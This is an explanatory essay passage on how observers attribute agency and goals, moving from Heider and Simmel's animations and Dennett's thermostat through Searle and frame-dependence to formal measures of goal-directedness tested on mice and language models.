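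Robots allow a more direct test, because experimenters can put one in the room or show it on a screen. Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues did this in 2011 with a humanoid robot called Nico, which asked people to help it move some books. People greeted and cooperated with it both ways. When it was in the room, they gave it more personal space and were more likely to obey a strange request to put books in the bin.

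Jamy Li's *The benefit of being physically present* (2015) reviewed 33 experimental works comparing physical robots with ones on a screen or with virtual characters. People generally found robots more persuasive and viewed them more favourably when the robots were in the same room. But they responded to a video of a real robot much as they did to a virtual character, so the benefit apparently came from the robot's presence in the room rather than from its having a physical body. Most of these experiments measured liking, trust or compliance, so a robot might score higher without seeming any more like an agent.

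Virtual reality can also create a feeling of presence. In *Revisiting the Heider and Simmel experiment for social meaning attribution*, viewers who watched an animation of simple shapes through a headset seemed to form stronger emotional connections with the shapes than viewers who used an ordinary screen. Text alone can also lead people to see some kind of mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how users credited even early chatbots with understanding and empathy because of superficial cues in their language.

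Observers therefore seem to need only a minimal body to see goals, plans or intentions, but they are more reluctant to attribute feelings to something without a body. This could matter for meaningful agency, because people who accept that a company has plans may still doubt that it minds when those plans fail.

### Whose goals the viewers saw

The women who called the large triangle a bully presumably didn't think that a piece of cardboard was cruel. *Agent tracking* treats Heider and Simmel's results as evidence that people interpret movement as agency even when they don't believe a real agent is present. Likewise, a theatregoer can say that Hamlet hesitates without thinking that the actor does. The women's descriptions show how people organise what they see, and Dennett would add that organising it this way is often useful. They don't show how people would answer if asked seriously whether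 a triangle can want anything.

The cardboard triangles had no intentions, but the person who moved them wanted them to look as if they were fighting. Viewers who saw a fight had therefore recognised a real intention but attributed it to the triangles. Similarly, the 75% score in the Berlin experiment measured how well viewers recognised the intentions of the people steering the arrowheads, which had none of their own. An observer can be right that there is a goal behind a movement but wrong about whose goal it is. That possibility is easy to overlook with a guided missile or a software agent, because the people who supplied the goal are out of sight.

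Sometimes no such goal exists. One viewer of the reversed film saw a story about Woman, Evil and Fate, which nobody had planned. Some of the original plan survives when the film runs backwards, since the shapes still follow and avoid one another, but nobody had the motives these viewers described.

People who rely on the cues can also miss an agent. A patient with total locked-in syndrome shows none of these cues. An observer who could only watch the patient would have less reason to infer agency than Heider and Simmel's viewers had when they watched the triangle, even if the patient were planning what to say once someone found a way to communicate.

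## What a thermostat shows about the observer's choices

Heider and Simmel's triangle only seemed to respond to the disc, since somebody was moving it between shots. A thermostat does respond to its surroundings. In a simple one, a strip of two metals bends as the room cools, because one metal shrinks more than the other. When the temperature falls below the setting on the dial, say 20°C, the strip closes a switch and the boiler comes on. As the room warms, the strip bends back and opens the switch.

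A thermostat has a sensorimotor body if the boiler counts as its effector. It has no living body, and nobody has found evidence that it has a felt one. Yet John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", held that machines this simple can have beliefs. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints the philosopher John Searle's story of asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy listed three: that the room is too hot, that it is too cold, and that the temperature is fine. Searle told the story to make fun of the idea. Daniel Dennett took it seriously, though he thought a thermostat's beliefs were very meagre compared with a person's.

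### Three ways to predict a thermostat

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. One of them, the physical stance, uses the laws of physics and the thing's material make-up. For a thermostat, this means working out whether the metal strip bends far enough at 19°C to close the switch. The strategy should in principle work for anything, but it often requires far more information than anyone has.

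Someone who takes the design stance ignores what a system is made of and assumes that it will work as its designers intended. A resident can predict that the heating will come on below 20°C without knowing whether the thermostat contains a metal strip or a microchip. This prediction fails if the thermostat is broken, and explaining the failure requires a return to the physical stance.

Someone who takes the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. A thermostat in a room at 17°C ought to believe that the room is too cold and want it to be 20°C, so it will turn on the boiler. An observer can predict its mistakes in the same way. If someone puts a hot lamp just below the thermostat, it ought to believe that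 the room is warm, so it will leave the boiler off even though the room is cold.

The intentional stance saves little effort with a thermostat, because the design stance is just as easy. It saves much more with a chess computer, because a player who knows nothing about the program can still rule out most legal moves by asking what a rational opponent would do.

One worry is that this strategy works for everything. Dennett uses the example of the lectern he is speaking from. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and then correctly predict that it will not move. But everyone already knew that, and the beliefs and desires were made up to fit. The strategy is more useful for the thermostat, because the thermostat's output varies and the strategy helps a resident predict when it will change. An engineer who understands the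 strip gains nothing from the strategy.

Dennett credits the thermostat with about half a dozen beliefs but partly withdraws them because the device has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment, so nothing inside it makes its states about temperature in particular.

Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. Engineers give it a camera that recognises shivering people, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. They also let it choose and buy its own fuel. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs without major changes, so its internal states become more specifically about heat and the room it heats. Dennett sees no point at which real belief suddenly begins. He thinks people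 differ enormously from thermostats, but only in degree.

### Patterns that exist whether or not anyone notices them

In *True Believers*, Dennett argues that observers are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact. He counts anything whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in great detail as a believer in the fullest sense, and he rejects the idea that belief is a fiction. His early work invited the reading that the stance is just a convenient way of predicting things, which might make agency seem a useful fiction. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes a passage in which he says that one can settle whether something is an intentional system pragmatically, without asking whether it really has beliefs.

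The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a difficulty for this view by imagining Martians intelligent enough to predict everything people do from physics alone, as an engineer can predict a thermostat. They would never need to attribute a belief to anyone. If people are believers only for observers who need the intentional stance, then being a believer depends on the observer's limitations.

Dennett replies that these Martians would miss something real. They could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares in General Motors, but they might not see that countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market. Similarly, a physicist who knows all about the metal strip may not notice that a microchip, or a resident switching the boiler on by hand, would also keep the room at about 20°C.

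Ignoring such patterns makes some events harder or even impossible to predict. In another of Dennett's examples, a woman says on the telephone that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to pick up some wine. A human who overhears her can predict that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian has to calculate the movements of every vehicle on the route to reach the same prediction, and can't understand how the human managed with so little information. Without the Martian's powers, an observer who gave up the intentional stance couldn't make the prediction at all.

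In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gives a more exact test of when a pattern is real. He prints rectangles of 900 black and white dots. Sending one of these pictures dot by dot takes 900 bits. But if most of the dots form regular bars, sending a description of the bars and a list of the exceptions takes fewer. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. The more random dots there are, the longer the list of exceptions, until describing the bars saves no bits.

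Suppose a log records a room's temperature and whether the boiler is on, once a minute for a day. Anyone who knows that the boiler is on below 20°C can leave out the 1,440 boiler entries, except the few that break the rule. The rule shortens the log, so by this test the log contains a real pattern. But "the thermostat wants the room to be at 20°C" shortens the log no more than "the switch closes below 20°C" does, so the test doesn't show that the pattern is one of belief and desire. *Le patternalisme de Dennett* (Engel 1995) makes the related objection that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for Dennett's purposes.

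The same data may also contain more than one real pattern. One observer may prefer a simple description that makes frequent errors, and another a complicated description that makes fewer. Dennett compares them to two gamblers who bet on different patterns and both get rich. Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations of a person to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. Dennett thinks this comparison understates how much interpretations can differ. The two scales never disagree about what will happen, but two interpretations of a person may, and each may succeed in some cases where the other fails. He thinks there may then be no further fact that makes one of them correct, so the choice is up to the observer. But an observer who relies on a pattern that isn't there will make bad predictions.

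### Four choices about one thermostat

Abel and colleagues give the observer a larger role. They use the conditions for agency that Barandiaran and colleagues applied to the bacterium, but count adaptation separately, making four. They argue that to tell whether a system meets any of these conditions, an observer must first make a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. For each condition, it is easy to find two reasonable choices that give opposite answers about whether a thermostat meets it.

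The first choice is where to draw the boundary. If an observer draws it around the switch alone, the switch just moves when the metal strip outside pushes it, so it doesn't look like an agent. If the boundary includes the strip, the system detects the cold and does something about it. Abel and colleagues cite the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person, depending on how they are using it.

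One could object that the switch and the whole thermostat are different things. A pianist can play a sonata that her left thumb alone can't, but nobody concludes that the ability to play is relative to a reference frame. Abel and colleagues recognise that the boundary may differ from the other conditions in this way, and say that their argument doesn't rest on the boundary alone.

The next condition is that the system be the source of its action. A bird that flaps its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not. Abel and colleagues rely here on work by Zachary Kenton and others, who developed a method for finding agents in causal models and acknowledged that the result depends on which variables the model contains. Suppose a model describes a heating system accurately but includes only the thermostat's switch, the boiler and the room temperature an hour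 later. Nothing in this model affects the switch, so the thermostat is the source. If the modeller adds the dial setting and the present temperature, the model is still accurate, but the thermostat is no longer the source because the resident's dial setting and the present temperature determine what the switch does.

Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, reaches a similar conclusion from physics. He argues that a system is an agent when a description leaves out what caused it to act. For example, a physicist explaining why a gas heats up under compression may treat a person pushing a piston, or a wind pushing air down a mountainside, as the agent without asking what set it in motion. But Rovelli doesn't think leaving out causes is enough for a system to make choices. Selecting one of N alternatives produces log₂ N bits of information, and in his model this requires an increase in entropy,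 roughly a measure of disorder. An observer can decide which causes to leave out, but can't produce that increase by describing the system differently.

The condition about goals is the hardest to apply. Abel and colleagues imagine a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C. One could still say that this is its goal. They support the point with a result from inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring a system's rewards from its behaviour. A reward of zero for every outcome fits any behaviour, because every action would earn the same. Behaviour alone therefore can't show that a system prefers one outcome to another. An observer also needs some principle for choosing among the goals that fit, such as preferring the simplest.

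One reasonable principle is that a system has a meaningful goal if attributing the goal to it helps an observer predict what it does. A working thermostat meets this standard, because a resident who thinks it wants 20°C can predict what it will do when somebody opens a window. On a stricter principle, attributing the goal must help an observer predict something that a simple mechanical rule does not. The thermostat fails this stricter test, because the rule "turn the heating on below 20°C" predicts its behaviour equally well.

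The last condition is adaptation. A thermostat that turns the boiler on at 18°C and off at 22°C adapts if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if its rule has to change, because it does the same thing every time the room is at 18°C. A more advanced thermostat might learn when the residents get up and change its rule accordingly. An observer could still describe it as following one fixed rule that takes the household's entire history as its input.

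Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They do not formally prove that agency depends on a frame or precisely define a frame in mathematical terms, though they think others could do both by building on existing work.

### Whether a relative verdict is an arbitrary one

Abel and colleagues argue that agency depends on a choice because it requires all the conditions, and each condition depends on a choice. This may be true of agency in general without making the verdict on every system uncertain. Some of their own claims are limited to certain cases. They say that the choice of causal variables sometimes matters, and that many systems are adaptive in one frame but not in another. The verdict on a particular system depends on the frame only if another reasonable frame would change it.

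Suppose the boiler fails, and a resident notices the cold, finds the fault and rings one plumber after another until someone can come that day. It is hard to think of a reasonable frame in which the resident isn't an agent. A brick presumably isn't an agent in any reasonable frame. A thermostat falls between these cases, so it illustrates how the observer's choices matter but is a poor guide to how often they do.

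Abel and colleagues say the choice of frame is arbitrary, and they could reply that calling some frames reasonable already involves a choice. It does, but having to choose doesn't make the choice arbitrary. A mapmaker has to choose a scale, and one that fits the whole country on a page is useless for finding a street. Abel and colleagues also leave open which principles for selecting a frame are defensible, so they haven't shown that none are.

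The speed of a passenger walking through a train is relative too, but people can still measure it. Physics also provides a rule for converting a speed from one frame to another, which at everyday speeds means adding or subtracting the speed of the train. Nobody has an equivalent rule for converting a verdict about a thermostat's agency. The comparison therefore shows that agency could be relative and still be a matter of fact, but not that it works the same way as speed.

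Some differences between systems also remain whatever frame or boundary an observer chooses. If the room cools, a working thermostat changes its output and the broken one doesn't. An observer may still deny that this difference has anything to do with agency.

### What could make one frame better than another

Predictive success is the most obvious standard, and Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could become a formal rule for selecting frames. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, explains how such a rule might work. On this account, a system pursues a goal when many different starting states lead to the same few final states. A room may be at 12, 15 or 18°C in the late afternoon, but the thermostat brings it to 20°C by nine o'clock. Someone who enters at nine can't tell from the temperature how cold the room was before.

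The laws of physics don't destroy the information about the room's starting temperature. Some of it ends up in the gas meter, since heating a colder room takes more gas. An observer who leaves the meter out of the system therefore sees more convergence on a goal than one who includes it, because the meter reading still distinguishes the starting points. Samengo compares observers to tailors who cut agents out of the world, and concludes that purposeful agents don't exist by themselves.

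But Samengo also explains why some ways of cutting are better than others. If a demon guards a hole between two chambers of gas and lets molecules through in only one direction, an observer who ignores the demon could say that the gas wants to shrink into one chamber. This description is simple and predicts well. If the demon works only on weekdays, the description starts to fail, and the observer needs a more complicated one. A good description balances simplicity against errors, and the number of errors depends on the world.

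Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter test, the unity condition. An explanation in terms of goals is justified if it brings together behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal may find food by smelling, digging or chasing. Each involves different processes in its body, but "it is looking for food" explains them all. A simple thermostat fails this test because one mechanism accounts for everything it does.

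Millhouse (2021) proposes judging a pattern by how hard it is to interpret the physical system as having it. If the system realises the pattern well, a short computer program can interpret it. A very short program could translate the position of a thermostat's switch into "too cold" or "warm enough". But a very short program could also translate a lectern's stillness into a wish to stay put, so this test probably has to be combined with a test of prediction.

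These standards lead to different conclusions about the thermostat, and people may have good reasons to use different ones. A resident who wants to know whether the room will be warm by evening can reasonably say that the thermostat is trying to reach 20°C, but an engineer looking for a broken wire needs a different description.

Usefulness to an observer is a worse guide to meaningful agency, which also requires that failure matter to the system. A thermostat on its own usually loses nothing when the room gets cold. If the observer counts the residents as part of the system, the system has plenty to lose, but only because the residents do. Including them doesn't give the thermostat a stake in the temperature.

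### Searle's distinction between real and as-if beliefs

Searle (1980) thinks that a thermostat has no real beliefs. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, he writes that people say a thermostat "perceives" changes in temperature because their tools are extensions of their purposes. He regards such talk as a metaphor that proves nothing about the thermostat.

Searle's distinction concerns intentionality, the property of being about something. A person's belief that the room is cold has intrinsic intentionality, because it is about the room whether or not anyone interprets it. A note saying "the room is cold" has only derived intentionality. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality* explains that Searle grounds the meaning of language in the more basic intentionality of the mind and brain. The third case, as-if intentionality, involves no actual intentionality.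 Someone who calls the sea angry doesn't think it is angry with anyone. For Searle, the "20" on the dial has derived intentionality, and the thermostat's wish for 20°C is only as-if.

Searle uses an imaginary case to argue that successful prediction can't show that something has real beliefs. He imagines sitting in a room and receiving questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. He follows rules written in English that tell him which Chinese symbols to send back in reply. The rules are so good that his answers look like those of a native speaker. Someone outside could predict his answers by assuming that he understands the questions, even though he doesn't.

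Some critics reply to Searle that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rules and the notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. In Abel and colleagues' terms, these critics have moved the boundary. Searle moves it back by imagining that he memorises all the rules and does the work in his head. The entire system is then inside him, and he says that he still understands no Chinese. His critics can reply that his head now contains two systems, only one of which understands Chinese. Both sides assume that understanding exists regardless of where an observer draws the boundary, but they disagree about which boundary contains it.

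Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, gives a clearer example of something that doesn't depend on an observer. If a man has a pain in his lower back, that is a fact, whatever anyone else thinks. The pain is subjective only in that it exists as somebody's experience. Feelings are a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks that a frame settles everything about agency, because the man is still in pain even if an observer chooses a definition of agency that ignores it.

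The distinction between intrinsic and as-if goals is less helpful when there is no evidence of feeling, as with a bacterium or a company, because we would need some other way to tell which kind they have. Searle says that any machine with real intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's, but he doesn't identify these powers precisely enough for anyone to look for them in a bacterium.

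In *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Dennett (1993) gives partly similar explanations of why the intentional stance works for people and for thermostats. Engineers designed the thermostat so that people could easily understand and control it, and evolution designed people to believe and want roughly what they ought to. Dennett admits that this explains little about how the machinery works in people. It also doesn't show that a thermostat has anything like a person's experience of being cold.

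### Who observes the observer

Another objection is that defining agency by recognition leads to the same regress that Barandiaran and colleagues described for individuals. If a thermostat is an agent only because an observer treats it as one, the observer must presumably be an agent too, and so needs an observer of its own. The regress could stop at an agent that nobody has to recognise, but then recognition isn't what makes something an agent.

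This regress is a serious problem for the claim that being treated as an agent makes something an agent. It is much less serious for Abel and colleagues, because a frame doesn't need an observer. A ball rolling down the aisle of an empty train has a speed relative to the train, even if nobody measures it. Similarly, a thermostat could meet the conditions for agency relative to a certain boundary and set of variables, even if nobody ever chose them. Dennett's patterns don't need an observer either, since a shorter description of the data can exist before anyone finds it.

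Dennett thinks observers have to see themselves as agents. He imagines Martians who could predict every human movement without attributing a single belief to anyone. But if they observe, form theories, make predictions and communicate, they must think of themselves as having beliefs and aims. Someone can take the physical stance toward their own body, but can't give up the intentional stance toward themselves altogether. So observers can't avoid the idea of agency. But an unavoidable idea can still be wrong, so it doesn't quite follow that they are agents independently of every stance.

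Samengo accepts that this view is circular, because looking for goals is itself goal-directed behaviour. On this view, a brain produces the self as a compressed description, in much the same way as it attributes agency to other things, so the observer and what it observes are in the same brain. Samengo admits to having no finished account of how this works. The circularity might be harmless if one could explain how a brain builds such a description without assuming that the brain has goals. But if the explanation has to mention the brain's goals, some goals exist before anyone has attributed them.

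### Three classes of information processing

Kagan and colleagues reject frame-dependence because they want agency to be an objective feature of a system. They don't want to rely on behaviour alone either, because systems that behave alike may work quite differently inside. Instead, they sort systems into three classes by how they process information, and represent the classes with equations like these:

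Class I: R = αI + ε  
Class II: R = T(I) + ε  
Class III: Rₜ = Tₜ(Iₜ) + εₜ, where Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

I is the input, R is the output and ε is random error. A Class I system only multiplies its input by α, which may change over time but doesn't depend on the input. It has no memory, and apart from the error, anyone who knows how it works can calculate the input from the output. An ordinary electrical resistor is an example.

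In Class II, T is a fixed operation that can change the input irreversibly and draw on a memory of earlier inputs. The main example is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it received earlier. In Class III, T itself changes. A rule, G, updates T after each output, so the system's past activity affects how it handles later inputs. Kagan and colleagues place models of biological neural networks in this class, along with some artificial ones. They think a system must be in Class III to be an agent, but that this isn't enough.

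They say a thermostat belongs in Class I, even if it adjusts its own threshold, and they list "classical on/off thermostats" among the examples. But they also list "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II. Bang-bang control means switching something fully on or fully off, which is what an on/off thermostat does.

The two examples might refer to different devices. Many thermostats turn the boiler on at, say, 19°C and leave it on until the room reaches 21°C. At 20°C, the boiler may be on or off, depending on whether the room last reached 19°C or 21°C. Such a thermostat needs a small amount of memory, which is a good reason to put it in Class II. A thermostat with a single threshold doesn't need this memory.

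Even the single-threshold thermostat doesn't fit the definition of Class I. If the boiler is on, nobody can tell whether the room is at 12°C or 17°C, so the input can't be calculated from the output. Kagan and colleagues include applying a threshold among the things a Class II operation can do.

The thermostat ends up in Class I more because of how it is modeled than because of the device itself. In the simulation, a switch alternates between two values of α at regular intervals, regardless of the input. This would be a reasonable model of a heater on a timer, but a real thermostat can control the temperature only by switching in response to it.

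The line between Class II and Class III also depends partly on the modeller. Kagan and colleagues turn a memristor into a Class III system by adding two quantities that change slowly with its past activity. One adjusts how strongly the device responds to its input, and the other shifts the input up or down. But these quantities also follow fixed equations, so a modeller could treat them as additional memory and put the device in Class II. Kagan and colleagues treat the ordinary memristor in much the same way. Its resistance changes all the time, but they say its operation is fixed because the underlying equation stays the same. Abel and colleagues' point about adaptation applies here, since the class depends on which changes the modeller counts as changes in the rule.

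The two memristors still differ measurably. When Kagan and colleagues simulated both with a regularly repeating input, the ordinary one settled into a repeating cycle of outputs, while the modified one's response kept drifting. That difference remains whichever class a modeller assigns, but it is less clear that it marks where agency becomes possible. The same problem arises with the methyl groups on the receptors of *E. coli*. A modeller can treat them as a memory of earlier sugar concentrations or as a change in the rule by which the cell responds to sugar, and only the second description would put this part of the bacterium in the class that Kagan and colleagues require for agency.

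## A mouse in a maze and attempts to measure goal-directedness

Kagan and colleagues sort systems into classes. Other researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness on a scale, as the degree to which a goal attributed to a system explains its behaviour. Their usual example is a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. A real mouse has a living body and presumably gets hungry, but the measures use neither fact. They need a description of the maze and a record of what the mouse does, or sometimes of what happens inside it.

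### Predicting which way the mouse will turn

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from Dennett's idea that attributing a goal to something is justified if it helps to predict what the thing does. Suppose a mouse repeatedly reaches a junction, and the cheese is placed at random on the left or the right each time. One observer assumes that the mouse turns at random and gives each direction a probability of one half. A second observer assumes that the mouse wants the cheese. The mouse's goal-directedness score is how much better the second observer predicts its turns than the first does.

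The second observer has to allow for mistakes, because a mouse can want cheese and still take a wrong turn. If getting the cheese is worth +1 to the mouse and missing it is worth −1, the observer predicts that it will turn towards the cheese with probability

q = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

Here β stands for how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. When β is zero, q is one half. As β rises, q approaches 1, and a negative β describes a mouse that avoids cheese. Many patterns of behaviour would get the cheese equally often. MacDermott and colleagues use this formula because it gives the most random of these patterns, the one that assumes the least about the mouse. They therefore call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness.

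The observer uses whichever β fits best. If the mouse turns towards the cheese in a share p of the trials, the best q is equal to p. MacDermott and colleagues judge a prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did, so the average score per turn is

score = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2

The last term comes from subtracting the first observer's result, ln ½.

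| Turns towards the cheese | Best-fitting β | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | infinite | 0.69 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | minus infinity | 0.69 |

The score measures the strength of the evidence that the mouse is not turning at random. If it finds the cheese in nine trials out of ten, its turns are about 40 times as probable on the second observer's assumption as on the first's. If it finds the cheese in all ten, they are 1,024 times as probable. A mouse that never goes to the cheese scores as high as one that always does, since neither result is likely by chance. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

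A system's score depends partly on the size of its goal, so a higher score doesn't mean that the system is trying harder. MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent that had to cross a windy grid without being blown over a cliff. They measured an optimal agent for each goal size, and the score for reaching the goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9 as the goal widened from one square to four. Both figures are far above 0.69 because the agent made many decisions. More ways of behaving lead to a large goal than to a small one, so reaching a large one is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. When an algorithm looked for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent was still heading for the nearest squares.

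Now suppose someone replaces the mouse with a steel toy on wheels and hides a magnet in the cheese. The toy rolls to the cheese every time and scores 0.69, the same as a perfect mouse. The measure compares the goal's predictions only with random choice, whereas the stricter test that the thermostat failed compares them with those of a simple mechanical rule. "It rolls towards the magnet" predicts the toy's movements as well as "it wants the cheese" does. MacDermott and colleagues cite earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others that is closer to this stricter test, since it estimates the probability that a system is an agent and not "just a device".

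### Changing what the choices lead to

Another way to tell the toy from the mouse is to change the maze. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly is very good at stopping water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

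The mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. It slides the way it meant to go 75% of the time and the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right in 90% of trials. Choosing right therefore gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. An experimenter can then move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or change the ice so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. After either change, left is the better choice. The mouse passes the test if it switches to left once it has had time to learn about the change.

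The experimenter could also install conveyor belts that carry anything entering the left-hand corridor to the right-hand one, and vice versa. A mouse would presumably learn to turn away from the cheese to get it. The toy would keep rolling towards the magnet and missing the cheese, although it had scored as well as the mouse before the change.

The method can also distinguish what a system wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the state of the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

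A thermostat on the wall fails the test because, if someone replaced the boiler with a cooling unit, it would still switch the unit on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooling unit, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat a program trained by reinforcement learning the same way. Its rules stop changing when training ends, so in general the agent is the training process, not the finished program.

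By the same reasoning, when *E. coli* evolved a weaker link between warmth and a lack of oxygen, the agent was the evolving population. A software agent such as the one that repaired the booking program is harder to classify. Its weights are fixed, but if an error message showed that a command now had the opposite effect, it would probably stop using that command. The agent, together with its harness, might therefore pass a test that a fixed game-playing program fails.

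As with the thermostat's switch, the result depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the model contains the mouse's position but not the cheese, the method will classify the position as something the mouse values for its own sake. If the model leaves out the mouse's choice, the method may classify the position as the decision. Kenton and colleagues write that "what is a decision or a utility node is frame-dependent", where a "utility node" is something the agent values. Still, leaving out the cheese makes the answer incomplete rather than arbitrary, since the mouse really was trying to get to that position.

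MacDermott and colleagues object that the method also requires the modeller to mark some variables as rules that govern the others. Without these marks, it finds no agent in a diagram of the same mouse and maze. But their own measure also depends on the choice of variables. Any system that behaves without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so they think it would be pointless to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text. They also concede that a measure based only on what happened can't separate a real goal from one that merely coincides with it, and that changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, may be a way to do so.

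### Willingness and ability

A mouse with a blocked nose might want the cheese badly and still find it only half the time. Its score would be 0, the same as that of a mouse with no interest in cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate wanting from being able. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

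(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

A system that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if those abilities are poor, and a system that does no better than chance scores 0.

Everitt and colleagues tested language models on tasks with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement contained a random error. The researchers also had the model estimate the height of a single block, to find out how well it could measure. They used its errors on that task to simulate the towers it would have built if it had measured as carefully in the main task. If random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers average 17, and the model's actual towers average 16.5, its goal-directedness score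 is 1.5/2, or 0.75.

The researchers tested eight models in the spring of 2025, and most were not fully goal-directed. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step towards building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, but not to the level its abilities would have allowed.

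A low score may mean that a model was also pursuing another goal. Everitt and colleagues, who assess only the goal stated in the prompt, point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short. That goal would conflict with measuring a block twenty times, much as an animal's need to save energy conflicts with its search for food. Their method also assumes that short tasks need less goal-directedness than long ones. A model that made little effort on both would get a high score, because it would appear to be doing its best with poor abilities.

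A mistaken belief about the maze can also look like a lack of interest. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid towards a goal, one square at a time. The prompt showed the whole grid. The researchers also trained a small network to work out from the model's internal activity where it represented itself, the goal and the walls as being. The resulting map was rough, often off by a square or two.

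Arghal and colleagues then checked each of the model's wrong moves against this map. On average, about 58% of them would have been right if the map had been accurate. In the grids with the most walls, the figure was 37%. Some of these matches must be coincidences, as there are only four moves and often more than one is right. The model may also not have been using the map that the researchers found. Its moves did not change when they altered its internal activity at single layers in the places where they had read the map. But the result makes it plausible that many of the errors came from a mistaken picture of the grid and not from indifference to the goal.

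The model also moved toward things that only looked like goals. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. After the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from its training text that keys help players advance in games. An observer who measured only how well the model pursued the stated goal would have counted these moves simply as errors.

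### Faults that a better formula could fix

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They divide their objections into technical ones, which they think researchers could easily address, and deeper ones.

In a maze without cheese, a careful search is no more likely to find cheese than walking about at random. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect, so their formula gives every mouse in this maze a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest score available there, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed. This objection is weak, because a score of 0 just means that the behaviour provides no evidence of goal-directedness. But their example does reveal a fault in the formula, which still gives 0 to a mouse that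 seems to have a goal because it sniffs in every corner for cheese that isn't there.

The obvious fix is to score the mouse's moves against the maze the mouse believes it is in, where there might be cheese around the next corner. Arghal and colleagues take this approach when they compare a model's moves with the model's own map. It requires finding out what the system believes, which is much harder with a mouse than with a program whose internal activity can be inspected.

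Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a stone that craves cheese but can't move, and a mouse that will fall into the same black hole whichever way it turns. They suggest that Everitt and colleagues' distinction between ability and willingness might handle such cases. But Everitt and colleagues' formula gives the stone no score, because its actual result, its random result and the best result its abilities allow are all the same, which makes the calculation zero divided by zero. This is arguably better than a score of 0, which could suggest that a test had shown the stone doesn't want the cheese.

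### How finely to describe a goal

Their deeper objection is that a goal has no single correct description. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar may want that piece, any cheddar, any cheese, or just anything that relieves its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. At a junction with cheddar on one side and nothing on the other, all these goals predict the same turn, so they get the same score.

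Experiments can rule out some descriptions of the mouse's goal. If the mouse runs just as readily to bread, it wasn't after cheese in particular. Arghal and colleagues cite a proof that experimenters can in principle identify a system's goal from behaviour alone if they are free to design its environments, but the proof also assumes that the system sees everything and always acts optimally. Outside such ideal conditions, there will always be a more detailed description that no experiment has tested yet. A better formula can't solve this problem, because it can only score goals that somebody has specified, either individually or as a range to search.

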